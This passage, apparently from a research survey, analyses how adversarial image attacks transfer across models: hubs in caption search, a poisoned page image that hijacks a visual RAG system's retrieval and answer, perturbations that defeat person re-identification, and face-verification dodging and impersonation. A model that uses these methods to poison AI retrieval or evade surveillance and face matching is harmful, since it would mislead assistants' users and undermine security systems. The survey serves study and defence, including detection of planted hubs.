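| AudioCLIP | 12.1% | 13.3% | 66.7% |

On the vision transformer, the adversarial hub was the top result only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub, compared with about 200 times as often in the caption test on ImageBind. It still appeared in the top ten for most queries, but ten results are 5% of the 200-photo gallery.

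A plausible explanation for the weaker result is that ImageBind places images and texts in separate regions. The average cosine similarity is 0.292 between two random images but 0.014 between a random image and a random text. Even a correct photo has an average similarity of only 0.311 to its caption, so the hub's average similarity of 0.392 to the captions was enough to outrank most of the correct photos. In search by image, query and gallery photos lie in the same region, so a photo of the right species can be much closer to the query than any hub near the centre.

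The large counts of captured queries therefore apply to caption search and are weak evidence about systems that compare photos with photos, such as person re-identification or face matching systems.

### Moving a hub to another encoder

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between models by making hubs on three of the four encoders together and trying them on the fourth. The table covers caption search on MS COCO.

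| Target | Ranked first, full access | Ranked first, transfer | Median rank, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% | 1 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT | 84.4% | 76.2% | 1 |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% | 597 |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 764 |

ImageBind keeps the core visual encoder of the OpenCLIP vision transformer, so whenever one of the two was the target, the surrogates included a closely related model. The two successful transfers were therefore not to models independent of the surrogates. On the other two targets, the hub was hardly ever the top result. It still ranked far above position 2,500, the median for a randomly placed image among 5,000, so the perturbation moved the embedding towards the queries, but usually not far enough to outrank the correct photos.

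A black-box method did somewhat better on these two targets, making the hub the top result for about 5% of captions after up to 100,000 queries to the target's embedding model. This method uses the target's outputs, so it isn't a transfer attack.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked an example image search application from Pinecone, a vector database company. The application used a version of CLIP that the attacker didn't have, and they made the hubs on the OpenCLIP vision transformer. With the bird photos, a hub was the top result for 7.5% of queries and among the first five for 31.7%. This shows that a hub can work on an encoder without the attacker having its exact weights, but it is unclear how closely that encoder resembles the surrogate. The search was also inaccurate without an attack, with an R@1 of 25.4%, which makes it easier for an irrelevant image to rank near the top.

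### One poisoned page in a document search

In retrieval-augmented generation, an AI assistant retrieves documents relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Newer versions store each page as an image and use an embedding model to match pages with written questions. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) inserted a single perturbed page into a collection of page images, aiming to make the system retrieve that page and generate an answer they had chosen.

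Their loss has one term that raises the page's similarity to the targeted questions and another that makes the attacker's answer more likely. They used a budget of 8/255 and repeated each attack from five different starting images. In the universal version, they optimised the page for 80 questions and tested it on 20 others, with about 1,000 pages in the collection. The table gives the share of test questions for which the system retrieved the poisoned page, with ranges across three answering models.

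| Embedding model | Clean R@1 | Poisoned page first | Poisoned page in the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 21% | 90–98% | 99–100% |
| ColPali | 67% | 0% | 5–6% |
| GME | 58% | 0% | 13–19% |

CLIP-L is a general image-text model, whereas ColPali and GME are better at finding documents. Shereen and colleagues mapped the embeddings in two dimensions and found that questions and pages were far apart in CLIP-L but close together in the other two. This matches Zhang and colleagues' explanation for weak hubs in search by image.

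The system never retrieved the universal page, even among the first five results, when neither the embedding model nor the answering model matched the surrogates. This result adds little for ColPali and GME, where the attack never reached first place even with full access. Only transfer to CLIP-L had a realistic chance, but the surrogates available for it were ColPali and GME.

The targeted version, in which the attacker picks one question, is a better test of transfer. With full access to the model, the poisoned page came first in all five runs on CLIP-L, in 40% to 60% of runs on ColPali and in 60% to 80% on GME. When the attack was transferred to unseen models, the page never reached the top five. Optimising against several models at once didn't help unless the target model was among them.

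Shereen and colleagues also asked image generators to draw a page for a single question, an attack that uses neither a perturbation nor any model's gradients. Pages from Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first in every run on CLIP-L and GME and in 60% of runs on ColPali. They attribute this to the text in the pages, which the embedding models can read. All three models were vulnerable to pages with relevant text because they are built to find such pages. Pages generated for all questions at once never worked.

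### An attacker who supplies part of the database

Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson (2022), in *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, consider an attacker who controls some of the images that match a query, for example by running a website whose pictures the search engine collects. The search engine first ranks photos by relevance to a written query. It then reorders them to show a fairer mix of people, using a method from the e-commerce company Shopify that compares image embeddings and favours pictures unlike those already chosen.

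The attacker doesn't know which embedding model this second step uses. Ghosh and colleagues trained a generator to make perturbations, limited to 10/255, that cause two public models to misjudge a person's skin tone and gender. They tried the perturbed photos on a search engine with three other embedding models, all trained on ordinary image classification. The attack therefore had to transfer to a different task as well as a different network.

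They measured how much attention each group would receive, assuming that the top result gets 36% of it and each later result proportionally less. The effect was the percentage change in attention for light-skinned men, the largest group, minus the change for the group that fared worst. It exceeded 50 percentage points for some result lists when the attacker perturbed every matching image, and was about 30 points when the attacker perturbed a fifth of them. The three queries matched only 75 to 131 photos each, so a fifth could be as few as 15. Relevance scores changed by at most 0.7%.

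The attacker couldn't choose who benefited, however. Making light-skinned men look dark-skinned to the models helped light-skinned men, because the reordering step promoted some of them as dark-skinned. Making dark-skinned men look light-skinned also helped light-skinned men, because it lowered the step's estimate of the number of dark-skinned people, so fewer of them were promoted. No version of the attack gave a minority group an advantage.

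The experiment therefore shows that a perturbation can transfer well enough to disturb a ranking, but not that an attacker can use it to promote a chosen image. The comparisons also had no random-noise control.

### Finding planted hubs

Hubs stand out because they appear in so many searches. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that runs 10,000 sample queries and counts how often each stored item appears in the first 20 results. In a gallery of 5,000 items, the average count is 40, while a hub that appears in a fifth of searches has a count of 2,000. The scanner measures how far each item's count is from the median, in units of the typical deviation from the median. The mean and standard deviation would be less reliable because hubs would inflate them.

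The scanner also groups the queries by topic and scores how evenly an item's appearances are spread across the groups, from 0 (all in one topic) to 1 (perfectly even). Universal hubs scored 0.92 and hubs aimed at one topic scored 0.06.

Habler and colleagues planted ten universal hubs among about 5,000 images in each of two collections. Their scan ranked nine of the hubs among the ten most suspicious items and all ten among the top twenty. In a harder test, they planted ten topic-specific hubs alongside 15 harmless items that also appeared in many searches. The harmless items filled the top ten, so a reviewer checking that list would have found none of the hubs. The scan found every hub when they restricted it to queries on the targeted topic, but a defender would have to know the topic or scan each one separately.

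The planted hubs were probably easier to detect than those a real attacker could make, because Habler and colleagues optimised them directly as embeddings, with no image and no limit on pixel changes. A perturbed photo is more constrained, and the hub that Zhang and colleagues made on ImageBind reached an average similarity of 0.392, below the best possible 0.454. A hub that transfers poorly would appear in fewer search results and might escape detection, but it would also do less harm.

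Habler and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the scanner may try to evade it, and that the scan depends on representative sample queries. The scan also becomes less accurate when planted items exceed about a tenth of the collection, because they then shift the median.

An alternative defence reduces the score of any item that is unusually similar to a bank of typical queries. Zhang and colleagues found that this defence cut the share of captions for which a universal hub ranked first from 85.1% to 0%, but hubs aimed at a cluster of captions still ranked first for 95.3% of their targets.

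### Does promotion transfer less well than disruption?

The digit experiment by Zhou and colleagues is the only one here that raised and lowered images with the same networks and budget. Perturbations made on LeNet and the two-layer network transferred better when raising images, if transfer is measured as the share of the full-access rank change that was preserved. That share was a little over two-fifths for raising images and about a tenth for lowering them.

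An advertiser gains little from moving an image only part of the way up a list. A promoted image has to outrank almost everything in the gallery, whereas an attack meant to make a search fail may only need a few wrong images to outrank the right one. Neither hubs nor poisoned pages reached the top of the results on models unrelated to their surrogates, except perhaps in the Pinecone application. The perturbed queries in the landmark experiments, however, measurably worsened results on networks that the attacker hadn't used.

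Promotion to the top of the results therefore probably transfers less well than disruption, but the evidence is thin. It comes from only four encoders in caption search and three in document search, and the comparison with landmark search mixes different models, budgets and types of query. A direct test would use the same surrogates to perturb the same photos in two ways, once to push them out of the first ten results for their own queries and once to bring them into the first ten for unrelated queries. It would then compare how often each attack succeeded on an independently trained target.

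## Person re-identification: transfer to new datasets and models

In the landmark retrieval experiments, the surrogate and the target were usually trained on the same photos. Person re-identification allows a stricter test of transfer, because there are several public pedestrian datasets, each with its own cameras and people. Researchers can train the surrogate on one dataset and the target on another, and give the two networks different architectures. The people in the queries are new to both networks even when both were trained on the same dataset. An attacker targeting an unfamiliar surveillance system would probably face all these differences at once.

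With a budget of 8/255, the strongest attacks described below cut the average mAP of eight target models from 77% to between 21% and 23%, even though the architecture and the dataset were both new. The effect is smaller on transformers than on convolutional networks and depends heavily on which surrogates the attacker has. The papers that report it did not test random noise.

### Six kinds of unseen target

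*Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sets out six test settings. Four of them combine changes studied in earlier papers with each other or with a new condition called cross-test, in which the target model searches photos from a dataset other than the one it was trained on.

In an ordinary cross-dataset test, the target model is trained on images from the same cameras that supply the queries, as if the operator had labelled footage from its own site. In a cross-test setting, the operator has installed a model trained elsewhere. Bian and colleagues consider this the most practical case.

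Their surrogates all learned from DukeMTMC, and the attack also trained on photos from CUHK03 and MSMT17. The table shows what the targets were.

| Setting | Queries | Target's architecture | Target's training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-dataset | Market-1501 | Same as a surrogate's | Market-1501 |
| Cross-dataset and test | VIPeR | Same as a surrogate's | Market-1501 |
| Cross-model | DukeMTMC | Different | DukeMTMC |
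| Cross-model and test | DukeMTMC | Different | Market-1501 |
| Cross-model and dataset | Market-1501 | Different | Market-1501 |
| Cross-model, dataset and test | VIPeR | Different | Market-1501 |

In the plain cross-model setting, the attacker trains on photos from the same dataset as the queries, so a good result is little evidence that the attack would work at a new site. The usual summary measure is the mean drop rate, which is the drop rate of the average mAP over all the target models, so accurate models affect it more than weak ones.

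### The mis-ranking generator

Much of the later work builds on the generator that Wang and colleagues published in 2020. They trained it with a mis-ranking loss, which is meant to make a re-identification model match a person's photo more closely to photos of strangers than to other photos of that person.

Training works as follows. The generator, a ResNet-50, turns a pedestrian photo into a pattern of noise. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell perturbed photos from real ones by examining them at three scales. It also gives every pixel a score. A sampling step turns the scores into probabilities and can keep only the most probable pixels, which limits the attack to part of the image. The noise is then added to the photo within a budget of 16/255, the surrogate computes the embedding, and the generator's parameters change to lower the loss

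$$L = L_{GAN}+L_{class}+\zeta L_{rank}+\eta\,(1-L_{VP})$$

Here L_GAN rewards photos that the discriminator accepts as real. L_class pushes a photo towards the training identity it resembles least, with a little weight on the other wrong identities. L_rank is the mis-ranking loss, and L_VP measures how similar the perturbed photo looks to the original. The weights ζ and η balance the terms.

With full access to AlignedReID, a model that also compares body parts, the attack reduced R@1 from 91.8% to 1.4%. Wang and colleagues then used generators trained on AlignedReID to attack other targets. Each cell in the table gives mAP and then R@1, in percent.

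| Attack trained on | Target model and its dataset | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | AlignedReID, Market-1501 (full access) | 79.1 / 91.8 | 2.3 / 1.4 |
| Market-1501 | AlignedReID, CUHK03 | 59.6 / 61.5 | 6.0 / 4.9 |
| CUHK03 | AlignedReID, Market-1501 | 79.1 / 91.8 | 28.2 / 34.3 |
| Market-1501 | HACNN, Market-1501 | 75.3 / 90.6 | 13.4 / 14.8 |
| Market-1501 | LSRO, Market-1501 | 77.2 / 89.9 | 14.8 / 17.0 |
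| Market-1501 | PCB, Market-1501 | 70.7 / 88.6 | 22.9 / 31.7 |
| Market-1501 | HACNN, CUHK03 | 47.6 / 48.0 | 4.6 / 3.6 |
| Market-1501 | LSRO, DukeMTMC | 55.2 / 72.0 | 15.2 / 19.4 |

Wang and colleagues describe the cross-dataset attack as almost as good as one with full access. The results for transfer from Market-1501 to CUHK03 fit that description, but from CUHK03 to Market-1501 the right person still ranked first for a third of the queries. An attack transferred from Market-1501 to an AlignedReID model for MSMT17 also left R@1 at 35.1%.

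With full access to the target model, the generator reduced R@1 to 1.4% at a perturbation budget of 16/255, but only to 24.4% at 10/255. Bian and colleagues later retrained it at 8/255 on IDE, a plain ResNet-50 re-identification model, using DukeMTMC photos. Against eight models trained on Market-1501, it lowered average mAP from 76.7% to 43.1%.

### Simulating an unseen dataset

A generator trained on one dataset has no reason to prefer perturbations that work on others. Meta-learning supplies one by building a small transfer test into every training step. Write θ for the generator's parameters, L_A for its loss on dataset A and L_B for its loss on dataset B. A training step then consists of

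$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\nabla L_A(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\nabla_{\theta} L_B(\theta')$$

with η and α as step sizes. The first update is only a trial. The attack learns a little from A, and the second formula measures how well the result works on B. It then changes the original parameters so that the next trial on A will do better on B. Over many steps, the generator should favour perturbations that it can learn from one dataset and use on another.

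Yang and colleagues (2021) used meta-learning to compute perturbations directly, without a generator. Subramanyam (2023), in *Meta Generative Attack on Person Reidentification*, applied it to a generator with a mis-ranking loss. Market-1501 served as A and MSMT17 as B, and the target models were trained on a third dataset, DukeMTMC. The table shows mAP and R@1 for attacks crafted on a ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale.

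| Target (DukeMTMC) | Clean | Attack without meta-learning | Attack with meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.9 / 78.3 | 18.0 / 24.9 | 5.8 / 7.5 |
| MLFN | 63.2 / 81.1 | 18.3 / 24.1 | 6.2 / 7.4 |
| HACNN | 63.2 / 80.1 | 42.8 / 58.5 | 43.1 / 59.0 |

Meta-learning cut the R@1 remaining after the attack by more than two-thirds on two target models but made no difference on the third, HACNN. HACNN was not especially robust. When Subramanyam used AlignedReID as the surrogate, the attack reduced HACNN's R@1 to 21.9% without meta-learning and to 6.6% with it. Meta-learning with a second dataset therefore did not make up for an unsuitable surrogate.

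MetaAttack, a later method by Yang and colleagues, shows the same limit more clearly. Bian and colleagues retrained it on IDE and tested only its additive perturbation, without the full method's colour change. The attack cut average mAP from 56.6% to 3.7% on IDE models trained on three other datasets, but only from 65.0% to 49.0% on eight other architectures trained on the surrogate's own dataset. Training on several datasets had helped the attack transfer to new data, but it still depended on the network it was trained on.

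Subramanyam also tried to make the attack less specific to the surrogate. The method finds the pixels of the clean photo that most affect the surrogate's triplet loss and dims them before the photo reaches the generator. For transfer from ResNet-50 to MLFN on the same dataset, this masking lowered R@1 under attack from 3.2% to 1.9%. In attacks from AlignedReID on models for DukeMTMC, however, it made little difference or slightly weakened the attack.

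In the hardest of Subramanyam's tests, the attacker had Market-1501 photos, sometimes without identity labels, and the target models were trained on the larger MSMT17 dataset. The best version of the attack, which used labels, lowered OSNet's R@1 from 74.9% to 56.1%. Without labels, R@1 fell to 66.3%.

### MTGA: changing the model as well as the data

MTGA, a 2024 method by Bian and colleagues, extends the trial-and-check step to networks. Its three surrogates are IDE, the part-based PCB and a vision transformer. In each simulated task, the trial uses one surrogate and one batch of photos, and the check uses a different surrogate and different photos. The loss pushes the perturbed photo's embedding away from the clean one, and the generator is updated after averaging over five tasks.

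Perturbation random erasing is one of two additions that make the check harder. It divides the photo into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and, in 80% of cases, deletes the perturbation from a fifth of the squares. An attack that relies on a single region, such as a bag that one surrogate uses, will then often fail the check.

The other addition imitates a target that learned from other data. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal values using a mean and a spread stored during training. Those stored numbers reflect the training photos. For an internal value f, MTGA replaces the stored mean μ_B with a mixture:

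$$\hat f=\gamma\,\frac{f-\mu_{mix}}{\sigma_{mix}}+\beta,\qquad \mu_{mix}=\lambda\mu_B+(1-\lambda)\mu_A$$

Here μ_A is the mean that photos from the trial dataset produce in the same layer, λ is a random number between 0 and 1 that averages 0.5, and γ and β are the layer's fixed parameters. The layer mixes the spread σ in the same way. If μ_B is 2, μ_A is 1 and λ is 0.6, the layer uses a mean of 1.6. The network keeps its weights but places photos slightly differently in its embedding space each time.

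The table gives MTGA's results in the six settings, averaged over three target models in the first two rows and eight in the others.

| Setting | Clean mAP | mAP under attack | Mean drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-dataset | 77.6% | 24.9% | 67.9% |
| Cross-dataset and test | 38.0% | 21.0% | 44.7% |
| Cross-model | 65.0% | 7.7% | 88.2% |
| Cross-model and test | 21.6% | 8.7% | 59.7% |
| Cross-model and dataset | 76.7% | 23.3% | 69.6% |
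| Cross-model, dataset and test | 38.0% | 18.5% | 51.3% |

The attack worked best when only the architecture was new, and about as well with a new architecture and dataset as with a new dataset alone. The cross-test results need careful interpretation because models trained on Market-1501 perform poorly on DukeMTMC even before any attack. Their average mAP there is 21.6%, and MuDeep scores only 4.5%. The 59.7% drop rate therefore amounts to 13 points of mAP on systems that few operators would want to use. The drop of about 20 points on VIPeR better indicates the harm to a system that works moderately well outside its training data.

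MTGA's drop rate on a new model and dataset is 20 points above that of the best competing method, but the competitors used only IDE as a surrogate, while MTGA used three models. Bian and colleagues therefore also retrained several methods on all three surrogates and all three datasets. The mis-ranking generator's drop rate rose from 43.8% to 59.1%. MTGA reached 64.0% with ordinary training on the combined models and data, and 69.6% with meta-learning. When the model and dataset were both new, MTGA reached 46.8% with ordinary training and 51.3% with meta-learning. Meta-learning therefore added about 5 points, much less than the extra surrogates and photos did.

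### AP-Attack: clothes, hair and shoes

Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce AP-Attack in *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion*. The method uses CLIP-ReID, a version of CLIP adapted to pedestrians. They reason that any re-identification model has to use details such as clothes and hair, so a perturbation that changes all of them should also work on other models.

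AP-Attack first trains five small networks. Each takes CLIP-ReID's embedding of a photo and produces a pseudo-word, a vector that the text encoder processes like a word. The five pseudo-words fill the gaps in a fixed sentence describing a person's top, lower clothing, hairstyle, shoes and carried items. Training moves the embedding of the completed sentence toward the embeddings of photos of the same person and away from those of other people.

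The five networks then stay fixed while the generator trains. For attribute i, write S_i for the clean photo's pseudo-word, S′_i for the perturbed photo's, and S_i^n for the least similar pseudo-word in the batch. The loss is

$$L_i=\max\big(0,\ \|S'_i-S_i^n\|-\|S'_i-S_i\|+\alpha\big)$$

This is the swapped triplet loss applied to pseudo-words, with α as the margin. The total loss is the sum of the losses for all five attributes and an equivalent loss on the embedding of the ordinary surrogate, IDE.

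IDE and CLIP-ReID were both trained on DukeMTMC. Against eight other architectures trained on Market-1501, AP-Attack cut average mAP from 76.7% to 21.2%, a drop rate of 72.4%. The best competing method in the paper, PDCL-Attack, which also uses CLIP, left mAP at 38.7%, a drop rate of 49.5%. The paper reports the difference between these drop rates as a 22.9% gain, meaning 22.9 percentage points. The comparison doesn't include MTGA, whose drop rate of 69.6% on the same eight targets is only 2.8 points lower than AP-Attack's. AP-Attack was not tested on targets that search a dataset other than the one they were trained on.

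In an ablation test, a generator trained only against IDE had a drop rate of 40.3%. Adding a loss on CLIP-ReID's ordinary image embedding raised it to 63.6%. Replacing the image embedding with one text embedding for the whole person gave 66.2%, and using the five attributes gave 72.4%. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from adding a second, more general surrogate, and splitting the description into attributes added about 6 points.

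A pseudo-word may also fail to describe the attribute it stands for, because training only requires the completed sentence to match the person. Information about shoes could end up in the pseudo-word for hair. Bian and colleagues checked this by finding the ordinary words closest to some pseudo-words, and these fitted the example photos. A test on labelled attributes would be stronger evidence.

For three further target models, the two papers report R@1 as well as mAP. The cells give mAP and then R@1, in percent.

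| Target | Clean | MTGA | AP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS (self-supervised) | 92.2 / 96.3 | 15.9 / 16.4 | 12.1 / 14.3 |
| PGFA (for partly hidden people) | 37.3 / 51.4 | 5.4 / 6.5 | 4.2 / 5.7 |
| CLIP-ReID | 89.6 / 95.5 | 46.8 / 53.7 | 32.7 / 40.8 |

PASS has the highest clean scores but still fails on about five queries in six under attack. CLIP-ReID is more robust and still ranks the right person first for more than half the queries under MTGA. AP-Attack does more damage to CLIP-ReID than MTGA does, but it was trained against another copy of CLIP-ReID, so only the dataset is new for this target.

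### Colour and infrared cameras

Some surveillance systems also use infrared cameras, which work in the dark. An attacker can see whether a photo is colour or infrared but may not know which kind the system will compare it with. In *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification*, Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) train separate generators for colour, near-infrared and thermal images, aiming for each to work on any type of system.

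The surrogate has a separate branch for each type of image and then merges their outputs. Before the merge, the attack pushes each branch's output away from its clean value. It also feeds colour photos into the near-infrared branch and near-infrared photos into the colour branch. A branch given the wrong type of image can use only features common to both types, such as body shape, which are also the features that a system matching colour to infrared has to use. A last term pushes each perturbed output away from the person's average in all three types of image.

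| Search | Clean mAP | mAP under attack | Mean drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour query, colour gallery | 76.7% | 33.8% | 55.9% |
| Colour query, near-infrared gallery | 60.1% | 45.5% | 24.4% |
| Near-infrared query, colour gallery | 56.4% | 28.8% | 49.0% |
| All three types together | 61.4% | 22.9% | 62.7% |

The surrogate was trained on RGBNT201, which contains images of 201 people taken in all three ways, and the targets in the first three rows were trained on other datasets. The last row tests transfer only to new architectures, because its targets were trained on the same dataset as the surrogate.

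Feeding images into the wrong branch raised the drop rate for colour queries in a near-infrared gallery from 10.4% to 24.1%, an improvement in the setting where it was expected to help. An older attack designed only for matching colour and infrared photos reached 30.1% there. A single generator for every type of system is therefore weaker against some systems, but its 55.9% on ordinary colour search beats the 48.1% of the best single-purpose attack in the comparison.

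### Transformers among the targets

The three recent methods were tested on the same eight colour models trained on Market-1501, so their results can be compared. The table gives mAP in percent. The third column shows the basic generator attack on IDE alone, the baseline for MTGA. The first six targets are convolutional networks, and TransReID and PAT are vision transformers.

| Target | Clean | IDE only | MTGA | AP-Attack | Modality-unified |
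|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOT | 85.4 | 46.9 | 24.3 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| LSRO | 77.2 | 38.3 | 14.2 | 11.1 | 29.5 |
| MuDeep | 49.9 | 18.5 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| AlignedReID | 79.1 | 53.8 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 37.6 |
| MGN | 82.1 | 51.0 | 24.0 | 22.3 | 39.1 |
| HACNN | 75.2 | 26.7 | 11.5 | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| TransReID | 86.6 | 68.4 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 58.0 |
| PAT | 78.4 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 35.4 | 47.3 |

With IDE as the only surrogate, the convolutional targets lost 48% of their mAP on average and the two transformers lost 20%. MTGA and AP-Attack raised the transformers' loss to between 50% and 56%, but both attacks used a transformer as one of their surrogates. MTGA's transformer surrogate comes from the same paper as TransReID, so TransReID is less new as a target than the label "cross-model" suggests. The convolutional networks still lost more under these two attacks, 76% and 79%.

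The results cover transformers, but not very recent ones. TransReID dates from 2021, and PAT and CLIP-ReID from 2023. None of the eight models is built on a large general vision model such as DINOv2, so the table does not show how well these attacks would work on a system based on one.

MTGA and AP-Attack also remained effective after JPEG compression, which many cameras apply. At a compression setting of 60, BOT's mAP was 31.8% under MTGA and 27.8% under AP-Attack, compared with 83.8% for clean compressed queries. Compression weakened the modality-unified attack much more, with BOT's mAP at 54.1%.

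### How much of the damage is noise

Zhao and colleagues ran their Gaussian-noise control on two re-identification models and two datasets, with the same perturbation limit of about 25/255 as in their landmark tests. The generator had full access to each model. The table gives mAP.

| Model and dataset | Clean | Gaussian noise | Generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Market-1501 | 0.722 | 0.537 | 0.010 |
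| ResNet-50, DukeMTMC | 0.650 | 0.421 | 0.009 |
| MGN, Market-1501 | 0.870 | 0.826 | 0.116 |
| MGN, DukeMTMC | 0.874 | 0.700 | 0.045 |

The noise reduced the ResNet-50's mAP by a quarter on Market-1501 and by more than a third on DukeMTMC, though Zhao and colleagues call its effect slight. The model's R@1 on Market-1501 fell from 89.5% to 73.6% with noise and to 0.7% under attack. The attack did far more than the noise in all four cases, but it had full access to the model. A transferred attack with a drop rate of 25% or 35% on the same ResNet-50 would have been no more effective than the noise.

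The type of noise used for comparison also matters. Wang and colleagues compared their learned perturbation with random noise on part of the image, at a budget of 40/255. AlignedReID's R@1 fell from 91.8% to 81.9% with Gaussian noise, to 51.1% with uniform noise and to 39.7% with the learned perturbation. The learned perturbation lowered R@1 by only 11 points more than uniform noise did. The test used a much larger budget than the later papers and full access to the model, so the relative sizes of these drops don't carry over to transfer at 8/255. It still shows that an experimenter can make an attack look better by comparing it with a weaker kind of noise.

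MTGA, AP-Attack and the modality-unified attack have no random-noise control, but the effect of noise can be roughly estimated from their tables. The least effective attack on the eight colour models, a universal perturbation designed for matching colour and infrared photos, lowered average mAP from 76.7% to 67.5%, a drop rate of 12%. If random noise with the same 8/255 limit lowers mAP no more than that, most of the 70% and 72% drops from MTGA and AP-Attack come from the computed patterns. The estimate could be wrong for individual models, since this attack had a drop rate of 20% on MuDeep.

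Weaker results are harder to interpret. Three attacks made for colour systems reduced mAP by 10% to 16% when colour queries searched a near-infrared gallery, and noise could plausibly explain most of that drop. The modality-unified attack's 24.4% reduction on the same task is more convincing, but it also needs a control. The best control might be the attack's own perturbation with its blocks shuffled, which keeps the pattern's size and texture but breaks its alignment with the person in the photo.

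## Face recognition: avoiding a match versus being matched to someone else

An attack on person re-identification lowers the correct person's rank in the search results. Face verification instead compares the similarity of two photos with a threshold, so an attacker can cause two kinds of error. Dodging lowers the similarity of two photos of the same person below the threshold, and impersonation raises the similarity of photos of two different people above it.

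In most laboratory experiments, impersonation transfers less well than dodging, as expected from simple geometry, but a low threshold combined with a small perturbation budget can reverse the order. Success rates also depend heavily on how closely related the surrogate and target models are.

### Both goals as conditions on one number

Let r be the target model's embedding of the reference photo and z′ its embedding of the perturbed photo, both of length one, and let τ be the threshold. The two goals are

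$$\text{dodging:}\quad z'\cdot r<\tau\qquad\qquad\text{impersonation:}\quad z'\cdot r\ge\tau$$

The reference photo shows the same person as the perturbed photo in dodging, and the victim in impersonation. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of 15 public face models, states the same conditions with squared distances. A squared-distance threshold δ converts to a cosine threshold τ = 1 − δ/2, so its threshold of 1.432 for ArcFace corresponds to a cosine of 0.284.

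Suppose a model gave every person a random direction in a 512-dimensional space. If we rotate the space so that one embedding lies along the first axis, its cosine with any other embedding is the other embedding's first coordinate. The squares of the 512 coordinates add up to 1 and every coordinate has the same distribution, so each square averages 1/512. The cosine between two strangers therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(1/512), or about 0.044. A threshold of 0.3 is 6.8 standard deviations above the mean, and only about two pairs of strangers in a trillion would exceed it.

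A perturbation turns the photo's embedding by some angle φ. Write z for the clean embedding and u for the direction of the turn, a vector of length one at right angles to z. The new similarity to the reference is

$$z'\cdot r=\cos\varphi\,(z\cdot r)+\sin\varphi\,(u\cdot r)$$

The first term shrinks as the embedding turns in any direction, which can be enough for dodging. If two photos of one person start at a cosine of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.3, a 65-degree turn in a direction orthogonal to r breaks the match. For impersonation, the first term is about zero from the start, so the match depends on u·r, which must be at least 0.3. A random direction gives about 0.044.

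The table gives the turn required for dodging and then for impersonation, using the same starting similarities of 0.7 and 0. A half-right direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the ideal direction.

| Threshold | Ideal direction | Half-right direction | Unrelated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33° / 12° | 48° / 24° | 73° / never |
| 0.3 | 27° / 17° | 41° / 37° | 65° / never |
| 0.4 | 21° / 24° | 32° / 53° | 55° / never |

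An attacker with full access to the model can move a face's embedding in the ideal direction, and at low similarity thresholds impersonation then requires a smaller rotation than dodging. A transferred perturbation keeps only part of its intended direction in the target model's embedding space. As it keeps less, dodging requires a larger rotation but stays possible, while impersonation eventually becomes impossible. A high threshold makes impersonation even harder relative to dodging.

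### Where real embeddings differ

Real face embeddings are not random vectors. Training pushes the embeddings of different people apart (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026, *Face De-Identification*), but people who look alike still end up closer than chance. The ArcFace threshold of 0.284 is evidence of this. Yang and colleagues chose it because it works best on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of 6,000 photo pairs, half of them showing strangers. If strangers' embeddings behaved like random vectors, a threshold of 0.2 would work better, because it would accept more genuine pairs and still wrongly accept almost no strangers.

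Grother and colleagues measured large differences in false positive rates between demographic groups for NIST, which also show that different people's faces are not evenly spread in embedding space. "Master faces", single faces that match many people, show the same thing. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) points out that, because such faces exist, an image made to match one person may match others too.

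These departures mostly help the impersonator. Some strangers' photos already have a cosine similarity to the victim's well above zero, so they need to move less. Two independently trained models may also place the same people close together, in which case a perturbation that moves a photo towards the victim on one model keeps more of its direction on the other. Experiments are needed to measure how much more.

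### Full access: impersonation is usually the shorter trip

Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation budget that fools each of their 15 models when the attacker has full access to the model. With an ordinary 20-step attack on MobileFace, a small network designed for phones, the median photo needed a budget of 1.44 on the 0 to 255 scale to avoid a match and 0.94 to impersonate someone. Impersonation needed the smaller perturbation on 14 of the 15 models. Yang and colleagues nonetheless list impersonation as the harder goal, which is inconsistent with their full-access results.

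FaceNet was the exception, at 1.17 for dodging and 1.31 for impersonation. Its threshold is high, at a cosine of 0.42, which should make dodging easier. But AM-IR has an even higher threshold, 0.46, and was still easier to fool by impersonation (0.92, against 1.41 for dodging). The difficulty therefore depends on the distance between the threshold and the pair's starting similarity, not on the threshold alone. A model may need a high threshold because it places different people's faces fairly close together.

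### Transfer: usually dodging, with telling exceptions

Li and Shao (2025), in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, give success rates for both avoiding a match and being matched to someone else, for many pairs of models. They tested on 3,000 LFW pairs with ten attack steps. The table shows their baseline, an iterative attack with momentum, with MobileFace as the surrogate. Li and Shao don't list their thresholds, so the table gives those that Yang and colleagues found for models with the same names. The two sets are probably similar, because Li and Shao follow that benchmark's choice of data.

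| Target | Threshold | Dodging, 4/255 | Impersonation, 4/255 | Dodging, 8/255 | Impersonation, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.23 | 40% | 38% | 90% | 78% |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 0.19 | 44% | 70% | 93% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 31% | 43% | 89% | 82% |

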